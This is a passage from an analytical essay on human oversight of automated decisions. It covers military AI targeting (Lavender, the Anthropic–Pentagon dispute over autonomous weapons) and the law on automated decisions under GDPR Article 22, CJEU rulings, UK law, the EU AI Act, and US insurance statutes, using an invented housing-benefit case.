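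The error rate's largest omission is the deaths of other people in the house. Two of the officers said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. At an allowance of 15, a hundred strikes could kill ten wrongly identified people and up to 1,500 bystanders, and the error rate would still be 10%. In The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), Sarah Harrison, a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, said that an army cannot set a tolerable number of deaths for a whole category of targets and assume that every strike within it is proportionate. Her objection would apply equally if people had picked every target. Nobody can properly fix the weight of civilian deaths in advance, because the value of a strike and the danger to neighbours differ each time.

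In its statement, the military says that commanders should judge a strike by what they knew beforehand, not by its results. This principle holds for any decision under incomplete information. But it makes careful checking beforehand more important, and the two sides dispute how carefully the commanders checked.

If the officers' account is accurate, there was no responsibility gap, because commanders approved the system after learning how often it was wrong. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. The officer with 20 seconds per target was closer to a moral crumple zone. He could not discover that he had the wrong man by checking the target's sex, and he described himself as nothing more than a stamp of approval. Lavender is therefore better evidence about nominal human review than about weapons that act alone.

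### Dignity and the number of strikes

Some critics of autonomous weapons think accuracy is not the main issue. They argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, so when it selects and kills a person, no one has recognised what was at stake. In their view, this would wrong even an enemy soldier whom an army may lawfully kill.

A gunner who fires at a map reference, like an autonomous weapon, does not consider the people there as individuals. A critic can answer that artillery is wrong for the same reason, but that would condemn much of modern warfare. The argument is more plausible if it requires somebody to think seriously about whether there is good reason to kill each target. A 20-second human check would fail that test as clearly as an autonomous weapon would. An army that refused a more accurate machine on grounds of dignity would also have to justify that choice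 to the families of the people its soldiers then killed by mistake.

Supporters of such weapons make the opposite moral case. A machine does not fear for its life, so it can wait longer before firing, and it does not want revenge. One of the officers said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. But people still decide how to use the machine and set its threshold, so its lack of emotion does not help much if they are angry. The Guardian also quotes testimony from an officer who thought the policy on civilian casualties was so permissive that it had an element of revenge.

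The argument that better targeting saves lives also assumes that an army will carry out about the same number of strikes. A better risk tool does not lead courts to arrest more people, but a better targeting tool may lead an army to find more targets. If analysts can approve 50 targets a month and get 20% wrong, they wrongly select ten people. A machine that gets only 10% wrong but produces 1,000 targets a month wrongly selects 100, ten times as many. This risk seems real, since RUSI found that AI could improve targeting but that the evidence from Gaza pointed more to speed than to accuracy.

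A commander might reply that the machine also finds 900 real militants, compared with 40. The expected-loss calculation should include that benefit. But he then has to say how many mistaken deaths those extra strikes are worth, so he cannot defend the machine by its lower error rate alone.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, disagreed over whether the armed forces could use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to remove its contractual bans on that use and on domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline. His *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the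 Department of War* (2026) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved.

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI systems are not reliable enough and, without proper oversight, cannot be relied on to exercise the critical judgement that trained troops do. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on reliability and that the department had not accepted. He described partly autonomous weapons, like those in use in Ukraine, as vital to the defence of democracy, said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical" too, and did not call either wrong in themselves. But he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, an objection that would still apply if the systems were more accurate.

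On weapons, Amodei mainly addressed whether the armed forces can delegate the decision, and left open whether they should once the technology improves. Someone who accepts the dignity argument would find this far too permissive.

The government's demand was about who sets the limits. Amodei said the department would contract only with companies that accept "any lawful use" of their models. It threatened to stop using Claude, label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its restrictions. Amodei called the last two threats contradictory, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He accepted that the department, not a private company, makes military decisions, but he would not supply a product for a use he considered unsafe. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow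 to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw "virtually no progress" on preventing either use in the department's new contract language.

A government can reasonably object to a supplier deciding how it may defend the country. But the legality of a use does not show that a system is reliable enough for it, and somebody has to check its reliability before people's lives depend on it. Amodei gave neither Claude's error rate at choosing targets nor a rate he would accept. Measuring one would be difficult. An army could test a weapon in exercises, but an enemy who learned what the weapon looked for would try to behave differently, and civilians might happen to behave in the way it had learned to attack. One officer in the Lavender investigation gave a simple example, saying that people in Gaza changed phones all the time during the war, so a militant's old phone could be in the hands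 of his wife or a friend.

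## Where the law requires a person to decide

The court official who wants a person to answer for each decision has some support in law. Several legislatures restrict decisions that machines make alone, and most of their rules apply no matter how accurate the machine is.

An invented case shows how these rules work. A national agency uses a system to decide applications for housing benefit. The system refuses a woman's application because it mistakes a single payment of overdue wages for her normal monthly income. The agency has checked the system against past applications and knows that 4% of the people it refuses should have received the benefit.

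### What Article 22 forbids

If the agency is in the European Union, it has to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*).

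The second condition excludes many trivial decisions. Choosing which adverts to show a customer is a decision about her, but the law restricts it only if it affects her significantly, according to ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about automated decision-making and profiling?*. This guidance from the British data protection regulator covers a former UK provision with the same test. Refusing housing benefit clearly qualifies. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 name it as an example of a legal effect.

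It is harder to say when a decision is "solely" automated. Suppose a clerk at the agency has to click a button before each refusal goes out. Under the same European guidelines, the decision falls outside Article 22 only if the clerk has the authority and competence to change the result and actually considers the case. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* describes a dispute over this kind of review. Four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after the company's software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

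The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* The court rejected the reading that the phrase "right not to be subject to" lets the agency automate its refusals until somebody objects. The agency could therefore be breaking the law even if the woman never complained.

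The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* summarises three exceptions. An organisation may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The woman has no contract with the agency, and her consent would probably not count because someone who needs help with the rent is hardly free to refuse. The agency would therefore need a law that authorises the system and includes suitable protection for applicants.

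Under the other two exceptions, Article 22 itself sets the minimum protection. The person must be able to give her own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated benefit decisions could include the same rights. They would help this woman because a single payslip would prove the system wrong.

### When a score is the decision

The agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having a contractor's software give each applicant an eligibility score and leaving the decisions to the agency's clerks. In 2023 the CJEU ruled on a similar arrangement in the credit industry.

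In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German bank had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had worked out the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it did not make decisions, since the bank chose whether to lend. The dispute was about whether the score was itself a decision. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically or that Article 22 covers the refusal of credit (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

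The court held that the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. If the bank's refusal had been the only thing that counted as a decision, OQ would have had no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated the score. The bank would have had to explain a calculation it did not know.

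In the benefit case, the contractor would therefore be making automated decisions if the clerks nearly always followed its scores. But if the clerks confirm 96 of every 100 refusals the system recommends, they may be approving almost everything without reading it, or they may be checking each case carefully and reversing the four that are wrong. The more accurate the system is, the harder it is to tell careful clerks from careless ones by how often they agree with it. To show that its clerks make the decisions, the agency would need other evidence, such as how long they spend on a file, what they can see besides the score, and which refusals they reverse.

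### An explanation she can use

In February 2025, the CJEU decided a second case, about what organisations must tell people about automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too poor. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

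CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* reports that Dun & Bradstreet must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, but does not have to publish its algorithm. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. The court that decided the case also thought a complicated formula would be a poor explanation, and that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

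A useful explanation for the woman refused housing benefit would be that the system counted her overdue wages as regular income, and that she would have qualified without them. She could then send in her payslips. Telling her that 4% of refusals are wrong would give her a reason to check, but not tell her what to check or whether her own refusal was wrong.

### Amendments that have not passed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU law called the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 would list the conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

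The Commission also proposed relaxing the contract exception. At present, somebody could argue that a bank does not need to automate its loan decisions because its staff can make them. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. EDRi, in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), welcomed a text that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. A later draft from May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also words the rule as a right. But its explanatory text adds that an organisation may automate a decision even if a human could make it, and should use the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods. The contract exception would still not help the benefit agency, though it might help a bank.

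None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 still applies. The Council of the EU (*Digital rulebook*, 2026) announced on 21 October that the governments had agreed their position, which could differ from the May draft. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, which Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026) expects in February.

Another part of the package could matter more to the woman. The right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case comes from the GDPR's rules on access to personal data, and the Commission proposed letting organisations refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* reports on a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec, who applied the proposal to four past workplace disputes and concluded that workers would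 find it harder to get evidence. The benefit agency might argue that the woman wanted her data only for an appeal. The Council's May draft is narrower because it would require the agency to demonstrate an abusive intention.

### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. The new text, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. An organisation judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The government can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

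The main difference is that most automated decisions no longer have to fit one of the three exceptions. An organisation may make them if it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data and provides safeguards. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

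A British agency could therefore let the system refuse the woman's application based on her income, without first finding the kind of exception Article 22 requires. If she were applying for a disability benefit and the system used her medical history, the stricter limits would apply.

The British rules rely more on people to find the mistakes that harm them. If 100 of the 400 people wrongly refused the benefit contested the decision and won, the other 300 would still go without it. Article 22 does not guarantee a better result, because an EU country could authorise the same system with the same safeguards, although its legislature would have to decide to do so.

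### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules on the system itself to the GDPR's rules on the decision. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it is malfunctioning, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and to stop the system safely. The system must be supplied to its users in a form that lets overseers stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, termed "automation bias" in the article. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

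Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not require a person to approve every refusal. It sets a rule for individual decisions only in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. An agency could satisfy Article 14 with trained staff who monitor the benefit system and can intervene, but still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody meaningfully considered the woman's application.

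Awareness of automation bias is also a modest requirement, since reviewers in experiments and courts have often failed to improve a machine's decisions. An overseer who knows about the bias can still overlook the payslip. The article does not require the agency to test whether its overseers reverse more wrong refusals than right ones.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems of this kind, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* records that part as adopted on 29 June. Clubic's *On a l'impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The 2027 date applies to uses such as benefits and hiring, and the 2028 date to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical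 devices.

### Doctors and insurance denials

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some states require a clinician to take part in particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. It would not apply to housing benefit, but it would apply if the same woman lived in California and her insurer's system, also wrong in 4% of its refusals, rejected a knee operation as medically unnecessary.

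The system may not deny, delay or reduce her treatment on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, can decide that the operation is unnecessary. That person must consider her own doctor's recommendation, her medical history and her circumstances. The software may help, but it cannot base its findings solely on data about groups of other patients.

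A clinician's signature does not guarantee careful review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires an insurer's medical director to personally review each denial on grounds of medical necessity, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on a recommendation from any other source.

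Both states are mainly concerned with refusals. A patient has more reason to complain when an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation than when it wrongly pays for one. Similarly, the system in Utah's prescription pilot can recommend a renewal but must pass doubtful requests to a physician.

### What the 4% changes

If the agency cut its system's share of wrong refusals from 4% to 0.4%, hardly any of the answers above would change.

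| Rule | Can the system refuse alone? | What the law requires on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not a public benefit, unless a law authorises it | No figure; the preamble tells organisations to minimise the risk of errors |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually, with safeguards | No figure in these articles |
| EU AI Act | Article 14 does not forbid it | "Appropriate" accuracy, which the provider must declare |
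| California's insurance law | Not on grounds of medical necessity | Regular reviews of the software, but no figure |

The AI Act covers the error rate in the most detail. Its accuracy rules would require the provider to state in the instructions how accurate the benefit system is, but the agency would still have to decide whether an error rate of, say, 4% was acceptable. None of the four rules permits an automated refusal just because the system makes fewer mistakes than people do.

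A single limit on errors would make little sense across different decisions, because wrongly refusing someone a home does more harm than wrongly refusing a discount. The agency would also be measuring its own system, and could choose easy test cases or count only the mistakes that people reported. Even an accurate error rate describes the whole group, and the woman needs someone to look at her payslip whether the system is wrong in 4% of refusals or 0.4%.

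*Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a German lawyer's guide, connects Article 22 to human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. This rationale resembles the moral claim to a hearing, and neither depends on the error rate.

The objection is that the law protects people from automated errors but gives them little protection from human ones. If the agency's staff would get 7% of refusals wrong, leaving the decision to them would mean 700 wrong refusals in every 10,000, compared with 400 under the automated system. The additional 300 people might reasonably ask why the less accurate process is treated as the safe one in law. Article 22 does not require the agency to measure its staff's mistakes or to justify leaving the decision to them.

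Adding a reviewer may not solve this, since reviewers can introduce more errors than they correct. But here the new errors would be benefits paid to people who do not qualify. If a clerk makes two such payments for every wrong refusal she corrects, her review still does more good than harm, leaving aside the cost of her time, as long as a wrong refusal is more than twice as bad as a wrong payment. Many people would agree that it is for housing, and that is a better defence of human review in this case than the assumption that people make fewer mistakes.

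The present rules allow for evidence about errors. A country that used Article 22's exception to authorise the benefit system could require the agency to test the system and its staff on the same past applications, publish both results, and suspend automated refusals if the system did worse. The woman could keep her right to have a person look at her payslips.
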